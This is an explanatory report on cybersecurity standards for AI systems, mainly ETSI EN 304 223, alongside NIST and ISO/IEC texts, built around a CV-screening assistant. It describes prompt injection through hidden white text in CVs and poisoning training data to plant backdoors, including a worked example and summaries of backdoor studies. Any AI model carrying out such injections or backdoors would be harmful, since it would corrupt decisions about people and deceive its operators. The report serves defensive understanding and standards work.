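# Cybersecurity standards for AI systems: what they require from design to retirement, and how far they bind suppliers

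## Security standards, and the parts of an AI system they protect

A cybersecurity standard for AI systems sets requirements for protecting them against attackers. A recognised standards body agrees on the text, and firms can choose whether to follow it unless something else, such as a law or a contract, makes it binding. The main one so far is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), published in 2025 by ETSI, a European standards body with roots in telecommunications. Two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have drafted another, prEN 18282, to support the European Union's AI Act.

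For example, an employer might buy a CV-screening assistant that a software firm built on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. An AI laboratory trained the model and runs it on its own servers. The software firm fine-tuned the model, or trained it a little further, on past applications. It also added an open-source document reader, free code written by volunteers, to turn PDF files into plain text. An attacker can look for a weakness at the employer, the firm, the laboratory or the volunteers.

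Information security has traditionally protected three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see data, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data or the system, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. If an AI assistant ranks job applicants, a thief who obtains their home addresses breaks confidentiality, a candidate who tricks the assistant into ranking them first breaks integrity, and someone who stalls it with thousands of enormous files on the closing date breaks availability. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a survey for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, defines the security of AI in the narrow sense as protection against attacks on these properties across a system's life. A wider sense also includes accuracy, human oversight, explainability and other features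 of trustworthy AI. The two senses overlap because, for example, a recruiter who reviews the rankings may be the first to notice an attack.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses nearly the same headings in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. But NIST (2025) defines integrity differently. An attacker violates it by forcing a system to perform badly against its intended objectives and produce the output the attacker wants. An attacker can do this without changing any files, so the candidate who manipulated the ranking to reach the top of the list may not have altered anything on a server.

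### The assets

ETSI names assets, the things worth protecting, across its provisions rather than in a single list. The CV-screening assistant has the following assets.

| Asset | In the example | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text behind the laboratory's model; the past applications behind the fine-tuning | Read applicants' personal details, or plant examples that skew later scores |
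| Weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | The laboratory's model and the firm's fine-tuned version | Copy the model, or swap in a doctored one |
| Prompts and configuration | The firm's standing instructions on how to score a CV, and its settings | Learn the scoring rules, or rewrite them |
| Interfaces | The connections that carry CVs to the firm and text to the laboratory's model | Overload them, or send query after query to work out how the model behaves |
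| Connected tools | The employer's applicant database and mail account | Look up, change or send things through the assistant |
| Logs | Records of inputs, scores and user actions | Read the CVs in them, or erase the traces of a break-in |

These assets have different owners. The laboratory holds the original weights, the software firm holds the prompts, and the employer holds the applicant database, so nobody in the chain can inspect all of them. Protecting one asset can also create another that needs protection. David C's 2025 blog post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. A firm that logs full inputs will store a second copy of every CV.

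Connected tools add the most to the harm an attacker can do. If the assistant can only write a score, an attacker who controls it can only produce a wrong score, but if it can also send mail, the attacker can send mail from the employer's account. NIST (2026) describes the focus of the draft new edition of its catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), as attacks on agentic systems, meaning models that act through such tools. Comments on the draft close on 18 December 2026.

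### Why ordinary software security does not cover them

AI is in essence software, as Bezombes and colleagues put it, so measures for securing software carry over to much of the assistant. Suppose a candidate sends a PDF that exploits a programming error in the document reader and takes over the firm's server. This is a conventional break-in, and it has a conventional remedy. Someone finds the faulty code, the volunteers publish a correction, and the firm installs it, which prevents the same attack from working again.

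Suppose the PDF contains white text on a white background telling the assistant to approve this CV for interview. (David C uses nearly the same example.) The document reader extracts the text, as its developers intended, so there is no faulty code to correct.

Such attacks are possible because a language model receives the firm's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text, and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all of it. The model has no inherent line between instructions and data for a programmer to enforce. In a database, programmers can enforce that line with parameterised queries, which prevent the database engine from treating what a user typed as a command. For that reason, David C argues, these attacks on language models "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that attacks on databases can be.

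Learned behaviour causes a separate problem. Programmers write out what ordinary software does, but the assistant learned how to weigh a gap in employment from past applications. An attacker can therefore change what the assistant does by changing those examples, and a reviewer who reads every line of code will find nothing. Checking the examples by hand can become impossible at the volumes that machine learning needs. Bezombes and colleagues reviewed the standards of 2023 and found that these seemed not to address tracing data and AI components back to their origins.

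A supplier also cannot prove that its defences hold. Cryptographers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions, but NIST found no comparable proofs for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, and pointed to mathematical results that limit what common defences can achieve. Many defences are in use because they appear to work. NIST (2026) has since announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. ETSI also warns in its standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls, so a firm that follows every provision can still suffer a successful attack.

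### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

In its draft *Cyber AI Profile* of December 2025, NIST separates securing AI systems from using AI for defence and from thwarting attacks that use AI. An example of such an attack is a fraudster using a chatbot to write a convincing email to an employer's payroll office, where the target is a person rather than an AI system. ETSI's standard deals only with securing AI systems. The British proposal behind it also covered cyber risks to AI and left out those that stem from AI.

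In most doubtful cases, whether the standard applies depends on the target of the attack. If the candidate uses a chatbot to write the hidden sentence in the CV, the standard still applies because the target is an AI system. A harder case is someone who bypasses the safeguards of the laboratory's model to get it to write malicious code. The eventual victim is elsewhere, but the attacker first had to defeat a protection inside an AI system, and NIST's catalogue includes such "misuse violations" among attacks on generative AI.

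Some harms have no attacker at all. An assistant that marks down older applicants because past recruiters did so is unfair, possibly unlawful, and not in itself a security failure. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) likewise lists attacks that target AI systems separately from harms through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is what NIST now writes where it used to write "AI".)

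### Five kinds of document

Laws, standards, codes of practice, guidelines and certification schemes all deal with how to secure AI. They are easy to confuse, partly because the same advice can end up in several of them. In November 2023 the NCSC, with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other partners, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. Guidelines are expert advice, and firms can adopt the parts they find useful.

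The British government then turned this advice into a voluntary code of practice, which it planned to submit to ETSI, according to its *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. A code of practice sets out how its author, often a government, expects particular groups to act. ETSI published its requirements as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a European standard that December. ETSI's text still refers to the British code, explaining in its definition of end-users that the group exists because of what "the voluntary Code" expects of others.

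A text becomes a standard when the parties reach consensus on it and a recognised body approves it for common and repeated use, according to the definition from the international bodies ISO and IEC in ETSI's *Writing World Class Standards*. Under the EU's regulation on standardisation, compliance "is not compulsory". A technical specification needs only the approval of an ETSI committee, while a European standard also needs the approval of the national standards organisations.

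A law comes from a legislature and binds every firm within its scope. Laws sometimes build on voluntary texts. Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which imposes security requirements on consumer technology, built on a 2018 code of practice. In a certification scheme, an assessor checks a firm or product against fixed criteria and issues a certificate if it meets them. Cyber Essentials, which the British government backs, certifies that an organisation has taken the minimum steps against the most common attacks. A scheme's criteria can come from any of the other documents, so a firm may hold a certificate for something no law requires.

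Standards bodies also publish documents that are not standards. NIST has "Standards" in its name, but it describes its catalogue of attacks as "voluntary guidance". ETSI publishes technical reports and guides alongside its standards, and its rules bar these reports and guides from containing requirements. CEN sets European standards for general subjects and CENELEC for electrical ones, and ISO and IEC divide international standards in much the same way. CEN and CENELEC can adopt ISO and IEC texts. A European standard that the European Commission requests in support of a law is called a harmonised standard, and it can have legal effects that other standards lack.

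### "Shall" and "should"

The verb in a standard's provision determines how binding that provision is. ETSI's drafting rules (2026) reserve "shall" for requirements that a user has to follow strictly to conform. "Should" marks a course that is recommended but optional. "May" gives permission, and "can" states only that something is possible. The rules forbid "must" except in direct quotation.

Under EN 304 223, a developer or operator that works with an external provider *shall* carry out a due diligence assessment and *should* ensure that the provider adheres to the standard. Only "shall" is binding, so the software firm has to assess the AI laboratory before relying on it. If the laboratory doesn't follow the standard, the firm can still use its model and claim conformity.

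"Shall" is also weaker than it sounds to a lawyer. A firm has to meet a "shall" requirement only if it wants to claim conformity, and otherwise breaks no ETSI rule by ignoring it. "Should" marks a recommendation, which ETSI's guide for authors says users are expected to follow unless they have a strong reason not to. It may also carry legal weight. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for the German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, warn that judges and contract partners could treat a relevant recommendation as something a firm knew about and had to observe.

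### Five phases

ETSI sorts its requirements into design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The ISO/IEC vocabulary for AI treats the first two as one stage and calls the last two "operations and monitoring" and "retirement". In design, the software firm decides what the assistant is for and what it may access. It also chooses whether the assistant can only suggest a score or can send rejections too, and that choice limits what any later attacker can gain. In development, the firm picks the laboratory's model, collects past applications, fine-tunes the model, writes the prompts and adds the document reader. Deployment begins when the employer connects the assistant to its own database and recruiters start to rely on the rankings.

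Maintenance may last for years, and the firm has to notice when others change parts of the system or stop maintaining them. The laboratory may replace its model while the employer is halfway through a hiring round, and the assistant may then score the same CV differently although neither the firm nor the employer has changed anything. The volunteers may lose interest in the document reader and stop correcting its errors.

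At the end of the system's life, the employer cancels the contract. CVs remain in the logs and in the fine-tuning data, and traces of them may remain in the fine-tuned weights on the laboratory's servers. The employer cannot delete those weights itself, so it has to ask the software firm, which has to ask the laboratory.

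## Baseline requirements from design to retirement

EN 304 223 has 13 principles across the five phases, detailed in 72 numbered provisions. ETSI addressed most provisions to specific kinds of organisation, so a firm has to know which kind it is to tell what it must do.

### Who has duties

Three roles carry nearly all the duties. A developer is any business, organisation or individual responsible for creating or adapting an AI model or system. A system operator embeds or deploys a model or system in its own infrastructure, or maintains it. Businesses that do this for others under contract are also system operators. A data custodian controls who may use the data a system needs and keeps that data intact. One organisation can hold several roles. The software firm holds all three because it adapts the laboratory's model, deploys the result for a customer, and controls the past applications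 it uses for fine-tuning.

The employer's role depends on how it uses the assistant. It is a system operator because it has connected the assistant to its own applicant database. If its recruiters only uploaded CVs to the firm's website, the employer could argue that the firm was the sole operator and that the recruiters were end-users, ETSI's term for employees and consumers who use a system. The distinction matters because only one provision gives end-users a duty, which is to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access.

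The volunteers have no role. Their document reader turns PDFs into text and is not an AI model, so they are not developers. For any external component it uses, the software firm only has to assess the risks.

Job applicants don't use the assistant, so they are not end-users. Read literally, ETSI's definition of a fifth group, "affected entities", also excludes them. It covers individuals and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output, but a ranking directly affects an applicant. The drafters probably meant people affected by a system without using it, since the next sentence of the definition adds that they do not necessarily interact with it. The error has little practical effect, because only one provision mentions affected entities, and it only recommends helping them during and after a security incident.

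| Party | Role | Main duties ("shall") | Main recommendations ("should") |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | Developer; custodian of its training text | Test the model's security before release; guard the connection customers use to reach it; record where public training data came from; issue security updates where possible | Share test findings with operators; let them try out model changes in advance |
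| Software firm | Developer; system operator; custodian of the fine-tuning data | Assess the laboratory and the document reader; analyse threats; limit the assistant's permissions; re-run evaluations on the laboratory's model; test the assistant before release | Ensure that the laboratory follows the standard; log changes to the prompts; use independent testers |
| Employer | System operator; custodian of the applicant database | Test before deployment; log system and user actions; tell recruiters about limitations and updates; plan for incidents | Analyse the logs; make sure it can restore a known good state |
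| Recruiters | End-users | Protect sensitive data | None |
| Volunteers | None | None | None |

### Design

Under the first principle, every organisation has to include AI security in its staff training, adapt that training to people's jobs, and require all staff to stay aware of current threats. The employer's recruiters, for example, would need to know that a CV can contain text they cannot see.

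The second principle requires a developer or operator to document, before committing to a system, the problem it will solve, its AI security risks and how to reduce them. Developers and operators also have to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", along with unexpected inputs and failures. ETSI doesn't say how to measure "withstand". No assistant built on a language model could meet a literal reading, since nobody has a complete defence against instructions hidden in a CV. A workable reading is that the system has to resist attacks to a degree that fits the risk, but the firm and whoever assesses it then have to decide how much resistance is enough.

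The provision on permissions is more concrete. When an AI system interacts with other systems, developers and operators must grant it only the permissions it needs to function, and must assess the risks of those permissions. The assistant needs only to read CVs and write scores, so the firm and the employer must withhold permission to delete applicants or send mail. But the limit depends on what the employer wants the assistant to do. If the employer wants it to send rejections automatically, sending mail becomes part of its function, and the provision allows it after a risk assessment.

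The third principle covers threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone could attack a system and what to do about it. Developers and operators must analyse threats and manage the risks, but the standard only recommends that they include attacks specific to AI. ETSI's examples are data poisoning, model inversion (working out sensitive details of the training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in that data). A firm could meet this provision by considering only conventional attacks. It would still have trouble meeting the standard as a whole, because other provisions require it to assess AI risks when it decides to build a system and when it adopts an external component.

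The analysis also has to cover new settings and unneeded functions. If the laboratory's model can read images but the firm needs only text, the firm has to manage the risk from image input. It might switch image input off so that the model can't read instructions hidden in an applicant's photograph. Operators then choose their controls by considering cost and their own tolerance for risk, so two employers could buy the same assistant, protect it quite differently and both conform.

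If a developer cannot resolve a threat, it has to tell the system operators, and they have to tell their end-users. For example, a firm that supplies CV-ranking software has to warn the employer that hidden text in CVs can sway a ranking, and the employer has to warn its recruiters. The level of detail is only a recommendation ("should"), so a brief and vague warning would comply.

The fourth principle, on human responsibility, is mostly advice. Developers *should* make it easy for people to assess a system's outputs and *should* build in human oversight. They must design and maintain technical measures to support that oversight only if they rely on it to reduce a risk. For example, if the software firm's risk analysis relies on recruiters to notice hidden text, the firm must give them a way to notice it, such as a view of the extracted text beside the original PDF.

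### Development

The development phase has 31 provisions, more than any other. Developers, operators and data custodians have to keep a full inventory of their assets, including how these depend on one another. For the assistant, the inventory would list the versions of the laboratory's model and the document reader, the prompts, the fine-tuning data and the connections between them. If someone reports a flaw in the document reader, the firm can quickly find out which customers run the faulty version.

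Developers have to build and tune models in separate environments, with technical controls between them and other systems. Training data may be present only in the training and development environments, unless it comes from public sources. The firm therefore has to keep past applications off the servers that process new CVs, so an attacker who takes over one of those servers with a malicious PDF will not find thousands of old applications there.

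In this phase, both developers and system operators must publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, and must create and test an AI incident plan and a recovery plan. An employer that thinks of the assistant as an ordinary purchase for the personnel department may have none of these.

Developers have to publish cryptographic hashes for any model components they make available to others. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. A firm that downloads a model can calculate its hash and compare it with the published one. If they match, nobody has altered the file since the developer calculated the hash. The check cannot detect earlier tampering, so a model with poisoned training data would pass. Hashes are of little use to the software firm in the example, because the laboratory keeps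 the model on its own servers and the firm has no file to check.

A firm that plans to use a released model has to re-run evaluations on it, so the software firm cannot rely on the laboratory's published test results alone. ETSI does not specify which evaluations to repeat or how many, and the firm would learn nothing about hidden text in CVs from a test of general knowledge. Still, re-running evaluations is one of the few checks a customer can make on a hosted model without the laboratory's help.

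Developers must assess the security of every model, application and system before they release it, and system operators must test before they deploy, with support from the developers. The employer therefore has its own duty to test the assistant, even if the software firm has already tested it.

ETSI requires developers to keep an audit trail in the design phase that covers the management of models, datasets and prompts. It also recommends that they log changes to prompts and other settings in the development phase. The two provisions overlap, and a firm that wants to claim conformity has to meet the requirement anyway, so the recommendation adds little except that developers can show the log to operators and end-users. Developers also have to document how they obtained public training data, in case someone later discovers poisoned material in it.

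### From deployment to retirement

The deployment phase has one principle, which covers communication with end-users. System operators must tell them how the system will use and store their data, how to use the system properly, where it is likely to fail, and when a security update changes something. An outside developer that holds any of this information must supply it. The employer would explain to recruiters what happens to the data they enter, but no provision requires anyone to tell applicants what happens to their CVs. Data protection law may require that, and ETSI reminds everyone in the chain that they can have obligations under it.

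During maintenance, developers must provide security updates "where possible" and notify operators, who must pass the updates on. Where an update is impossible, the developer must have another plan for reducing the risk. Retraining may change a model's behavior in unintended ways, so ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new model and testing it again.

System operators have to tell end-users before they update a model, so if the laboratory replaces its model halfway through a hiring round, the software firm has to warn the recruiters. But the laboratory has a clear duty to notify the firm only of security updates, and the firm may not be told about other changes that it has to warn recruiters about. For those changes, the laboratory *should* help operators adjust, for example with previews or with fixed versions that customers can stay on for a while.

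System operators have to log system and user actions. They *should* analyse the logs for security breaches and unexpected behaviour, and together with developers they *should* watch for gradual changes in performance.

The last phase has two provisions, both worded with "shall". When developers and operators hand over data or models, or shut a system down, they must involve data custodians and dispose of the data and models securely.

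### Where the weaker verb falls

Of the 72 provisions, 45 contain only "shall", 23 contain only "should", and four contain both.

| Phase | Provisions | "Shall" only | "Should" only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 26 | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Development | 31 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| Deployment | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Maintenance | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| End of life | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 45 | 23 | 4 |

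Maintenance is the only phase in which recommendations outnumber requirements, although it may well last longer than all the others together. Nearly four-fifths of the provisions concern design and development. This makes some sense, because it is easier to limit the assistant's permissions before anyone depends on it. But some attacks, such as sending the assistant a doctored CV, are possible only once it is in use.

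The count is a rough guide, because a provision on newsletters counts as much as one on access to training data. Some of the requirements are also loosely worded. For example, a developer has to put "proportionate protections" in place for confidential model weights, but "proportionate" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Even so, three of the recommendations matter a lot in practice.

The ETSI standard requires developers and operators to test, but only recommends that they use independent testers with the right skills. A software firm's own programmers can therefore test the assistant they built and declare it secure. ETSI wrote the standard as a baseline for businesses of every size, and a five-person company may be unable to pay for outside testers or find any who understand language models. That is a fair reason not to require independent testing of everyone, but the standard makes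 no distinction by size, and the reason is much weaker for a large laboratory that can easily afford it.

Developers also *should* share their test results with system operators. If the software firm discovers that white text changes a ranking in one case out of ten, and thinks it can fix this by spring, it could argue that it has nothing to report yet, because the duty to pass on unresolved threats covers only those that a developer *cannot* resolve. The employer, which has to run its own tests, might then spend money to discover what the firm already knows. The firm may reply that a detailed list of weaknesses is dangerous if it leaks. It could address that concern by sharing the list in confidence with customers who are about to deploy the assistant.

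The last is the analysis of logs, where the weaker verb is hardest to defend. An employer can record everything the assistant does, never look at the records, and still conform. Unread logs still help investigators after an incident, which is one of the purposes ETSI gives for keeping them, but somebody has to notice the incident first. A hidden sentence that moves one candidate from fortieth place to first causes no crash and sets off no alarm. A requirement to review the logs at intervals of the operator's own choosing would have put very little burden on a small employer.

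### Due diligence on an external provider

Provision 5.1.2-7 requires a firm to carry out due diligence on an external provider but only recommends ensuring that the provider follows the standard. This largely determines how far the standard reaches beyond the firm that adopts it. ETSI defines neither "due diligence" nor "external provider". The provision on external components is slightly more detailed. It requires a firm to assess risks specific to AI, in line with its existing software development processes, but leaves the firm to decide what to ask. A firm that uses a one-page questionnaire could just add a few questions about AI. A careful firm would want to know who at the laboratory has access to the model's weights, how the laboratory tests its models, how much notice it gives before replacing one, and how soon it would report a break-in.

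It is also unclear whether the volunteers are an external provider, since a firm that downloads free code does not obviously "work with" the people who wrote it. This makes little difference, because the firm has to assess their document reader as an external component either way.

If the laboratory's answers are bad, Provision 5.1.2-7 does not forbid the firm to use the model, but a provision under the seventh principle, on the supply chain, sets mandatory ("shall") requirements. A system operator that uses a model or component without good documentation or security must be able to justify the choice in writing, for example because no other supplier exists. It must also assess the risk, introduce controls to reduce it, and share the written justification with end-users, in this case the recruiters. The firm does not need such a justification if the laboratory has good security and documentation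 but has never adopted the European standard, which seems right.

There is a good case for the weaker verb. A firm that must "ensure" that another organisation follows a standard is responsible for that organisation's conduct. A large laboratory has little reason to open its records to one small customer, and the customer cannot force it to. If ETSI had written "shall", the software firm could not claim conformity until the laboratory also conformed, even if the firm had done everything else required of it. Many firms would have to stop using the model or stop claiming conformity, and some would probably settle for a signed statement from the laboratory that they could not check.

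Only the laboratory can inspect the original weights and training data, so the software firm depends on it most for what the firm cannot check itself. The recommendation also has no effect further up the supply chain. The standard requires a laboratory to assess the companies that sell it data only if the laboratory follows the standard. If it does not, the software firm's own due diligence may never reach those companies.

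As a compromise, the standard could have required a firm to ask whether its provider follows it, and to record the answer and any departures. Even a small firm could have done this, and the employer would have learned where the protection ends. Without such a requirement, the firm's customers have to demand this in a contract, or legislators have to require it by law.

ETSI also mostly uses "should" where a firm would have to ensure another firm's good conduct. Operators *should* get assurance that an outside party responsible for AI security risks can deal with them, and firms that use cloud services *should* have contracts that support compliance. ETSI uses stronger wording for the duties to publish hashes, notify operators of security updates and warn them of unresolved threats, which also run from one firm to another but only require handing over information.

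### How the text came about

The British code of practice came out in January 2025, three months before ETSI's technical specification. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article from the trade association techUK, names the NCSC guidelines and the code as the two documents the standard builds on. Cadzow, who co-wrote the ENISA survey, described the specification in workshop slides as the product of the British public consultation on the code.

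ETSI (2025) announced the specification as having 13 principles and 72 "trackable principles" across five phases. The version published as a European standard in December 2025 has the same numbers, so the structure did not change when the specification became a standard.

ETSI did change the list of references. A standard's normative references are documents that a reader needs in order to apply it, while its informative references are only background. The specification listed 21 documents as normative, including the NCSC guidelines, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 on managing information security, a quick guide from Google and a beta version of OpenAI's framework for handling dangerous capabilities. A firm trying to conform might reasonably have been unsure how to apply OpenAI's internal policy. In the European standard, ETSI moved all 21 to the informative list and left the normative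 list empty. A firm can now apply the standard from its text alone, without having to read the guidelines that started the process.

National standards bodies considered the text from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted it on the closing day. Its new status gave those bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. None of this obliges a firm to follow it. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* calls it the first "globally applicable" European standard on AI cybersecurity. Laboratories outside Europe can adopt it as easily as those in Europe.

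### Other baselines

The American counterparts are unfinished. NIST released a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The Profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes an organisation should reach, such as detecting attacks or recovering from them. A "community profile" adapts this list to the shared needs of one group, and NIST already has such profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications.

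An employer whose security programme already follows the framework could fit the assistant into that programme without starting again. ETSI is clearer about who has to do what, because it assigns duties to developers, operators and data custodians.

NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026. For a working session on 28 April, NIST (2026) circulated proposed changes to the Profile's elements and contents in response to comments, and two more sessions followed in May. As of November, the project's page, under the new name *Cyber SI Profile*, still offered the preliminary draft and listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

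NIST's control overlays go into more detail. Organisations choose a baseline of security controls from NIST's large catalogue, SP 800-53, according to the harm that a breach would do. An overlay adapts that baseline to one kind of system by adding controls and explaining how to apply them. In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the first overlay, for predictive AI. In one of its two use cases, an employer screens job candidates with a model that scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the first round of selection. The employer later updates the model with the results of interviews and hires.

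The outline works through 11 sample controls. Six of them are not in the moderate baseline that NIST assumes an organisation already has. On several points they are more specific than ETSI's provisions:

- On permissions, ETSI has a single sentence about granting only what a system needs. NIST suggests separate identities for the training process, the live service and the monitoring tools, with each account limited to particular datasets.
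- On monitoring, ETSI recommends that operators analyse their logs. NIST describes automated tools that watch activity in real time, look for attempts to poison or mislead the model, and alert the right staff.
- On release, ETSI requires a security assessment but no pass mark. NIST does not expect an organisation to deploy a model until it meets quality measures that the organisation has set.

The overlay is more detailed but still voluntary, and organisations can tailor its controls. It may also fit the CV-screening assistant badly. It matches the assistant's task, but the assistant is built on a language model, and NIST planned a separate volume for generative AI. The outline recommends checking incoming data for commands, much as programs check for attacks on databases. If David C is right that language models do not separate commands from data, this check would probably miss many instructions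 hidden in ordinary prose. NIST allows organisations to combine overlays, so the software firm would probably need both volumes, and perhaps the planned ones for developers and AI agents.

NIST aimed to publish drafts of the overview and the first overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), and to finish the series in 2027. But as of 20 October 2026, the latest overlay text on NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was still the January outline.

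ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, the international standard on security threats to AI systems, on 14 October 2026. It provides guidance on threats and how to detect and reduce them, for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. It therefore gives the software firm advice rather than requirements like those in ETSI's text.

The two standards are also organised differently, ETSI's by phase and the main part of the ISO/IEC text by attack. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary on the standard, the ISO/IEC text covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page on what each one is, what harm it could do, and how to detect and limit it. An annex maps the attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they affect. A firm could use the ISO/IEC standard to identify threats for the analysis that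 ETSI's standard requires.

ISO27001security criticises the ISO/IEC standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely disregarding accidents, design flaws and insiders. A recruiter who copies the applicant database before leaving for a competitor may do more damage than a candidate who uses white text. The standard's defenders could answer that general security standards already cover dishonest staff and power cuts, and that a document on AI should deal with what is new. That answer holds only if the firm also follows a general standard. NIST likewise assumes in its overlays that the organisation already has a working security programme.

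These texts agree on much, partly because they draw on the same material. OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security, maintains a 384-page guide to AI security. According to OWASP's *AI Exchange*, the guide shaped both ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. ETSI cites the guide under ten of its 13 principles, more than any other source, and cites the NCSC guidelines under seven. When two of these baselines recommend the same control, the second may therefore be mostly repeating the first.

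## Data poisoning

Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from so that the model misbehaves later. Suppose a staffing agency wants employers to hire its candidates. It slips fake applications into the past applications that the software firm uses for fine-tuning. Each fake mentions the agency and is marked as a successful hire. The assistant may then learn to favour anyone the agency sends, and a recruiter who reads the new CVs will find nothing wrong with them.

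### Poisoned data, poisoned models and bad data

ETSI defines data poisoning partly by its purpose, which is to compromise a system's performance or behaviour by introducing malicious data into a training dataset. Past applicants who exaggerated their degrees also put false statements into the firm's data, but they wanted to deceive a recruiter, not compromise a model, so their applications are bad data but not poison. Nor is it poisoning when old applications no longer resemble new ones because the job market has changed, a problem known as data drift. The US National Security Agency and its partner agencies treat poisoned data and data drift as separate risks in their guidance on AI data (NSA, 2025). A firm can find many honest errors by checking a sample, because nobody has tried to hide them, but it may miss poisoned examples that an attacker has chosen to look ordinary.

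CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the draft prEN 18282, distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a pre-trained component that someone else will build on. If a firm downloads a tampered open model and builds an assistant on it, the assistant will malfunction even if the firm's own applications have no flaws.

The line between data poisoning and model poisoning is harder to draw if an attacker plants text on public web pages and the AI laboratory trains its model on them. For the laboratory, this is data poisoning. But the software firm receives a finished model with a hidden fault and cannot inspect the data behind it, just as if someone had doctored the model. The draft's term "model poisoning" doesn't strictly fit, because the attacker never touched the model. It still makes sense for the firm to treat it as model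 poisoning, since it has the same few defences either way. A doctored document reader is ordinary malicious software rather than either kind of poisoning, because the reader was not trained on data.

A backdoor is one possible result of poisoning. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker chose. Poisoning can also make a model worse overall or bias its opinions without a trigger. Someone with access to a model's weights can also train a backdoor into it without using the original training data.

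### Why a few examples can be enough

Suppose the firm has 10,000 genuine past applications, and employers hired one applicant in ten. The agency adds 50 invented applications, all marked as hired and containing an unusual phrase that no genuine applicant used. The overall hiring rate in the data rises from 10% to about 10.4%, a change few people would notice. But among applications with the phrase, the hiring rate is 100%.

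The firm then adds another 90,000 genuine applications. The poisoned share falls from about 0.5% to 0.05%, and the overall hiring rate returns almost to 10%. Every application containing the phrase is still recorded as a hire, because none of the new applications contain it. A random sample of 500 applications would include no poisoned ones nearly 80% of the time.

Language models don't store tables of phrases, and they learn a pattern only after a certain number of exposures. Still, the example shows why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share when the attacker wants a backdoor. General damage depends on the share instead. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text with a controlled fraction corrupted, and found that predictions on clean text worsened roughly as a power of that fraction.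 An attacker who wants to ruin a whole model therefore has to supply a lot of bad text.

### The 250-document study

The main evidence on backdoors comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave larger models more text, as developers normally do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smallest sizes and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

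The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers counted the attack as a success if adding the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. This was true even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

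Souly and colleagues then tested fine-tuning, which is closer to the software firm's situation. They fine-tuned an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when they raised the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could reach only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved normally and did about as well on standard tests as models fine-tuned on clean data.

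There are two good reasons not to read too much into the number 250. First, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that gibberish is a simple behaviour, that the models were much smaller than the leading ones, and that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model leak data. The paper still accepts that the study makes poisoning more plausible. Second, Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages, in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant.

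In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on text that was 0.1% poison, then used three further stages of clean training to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. The poisoned models matched clean ones on ordinary tasks.

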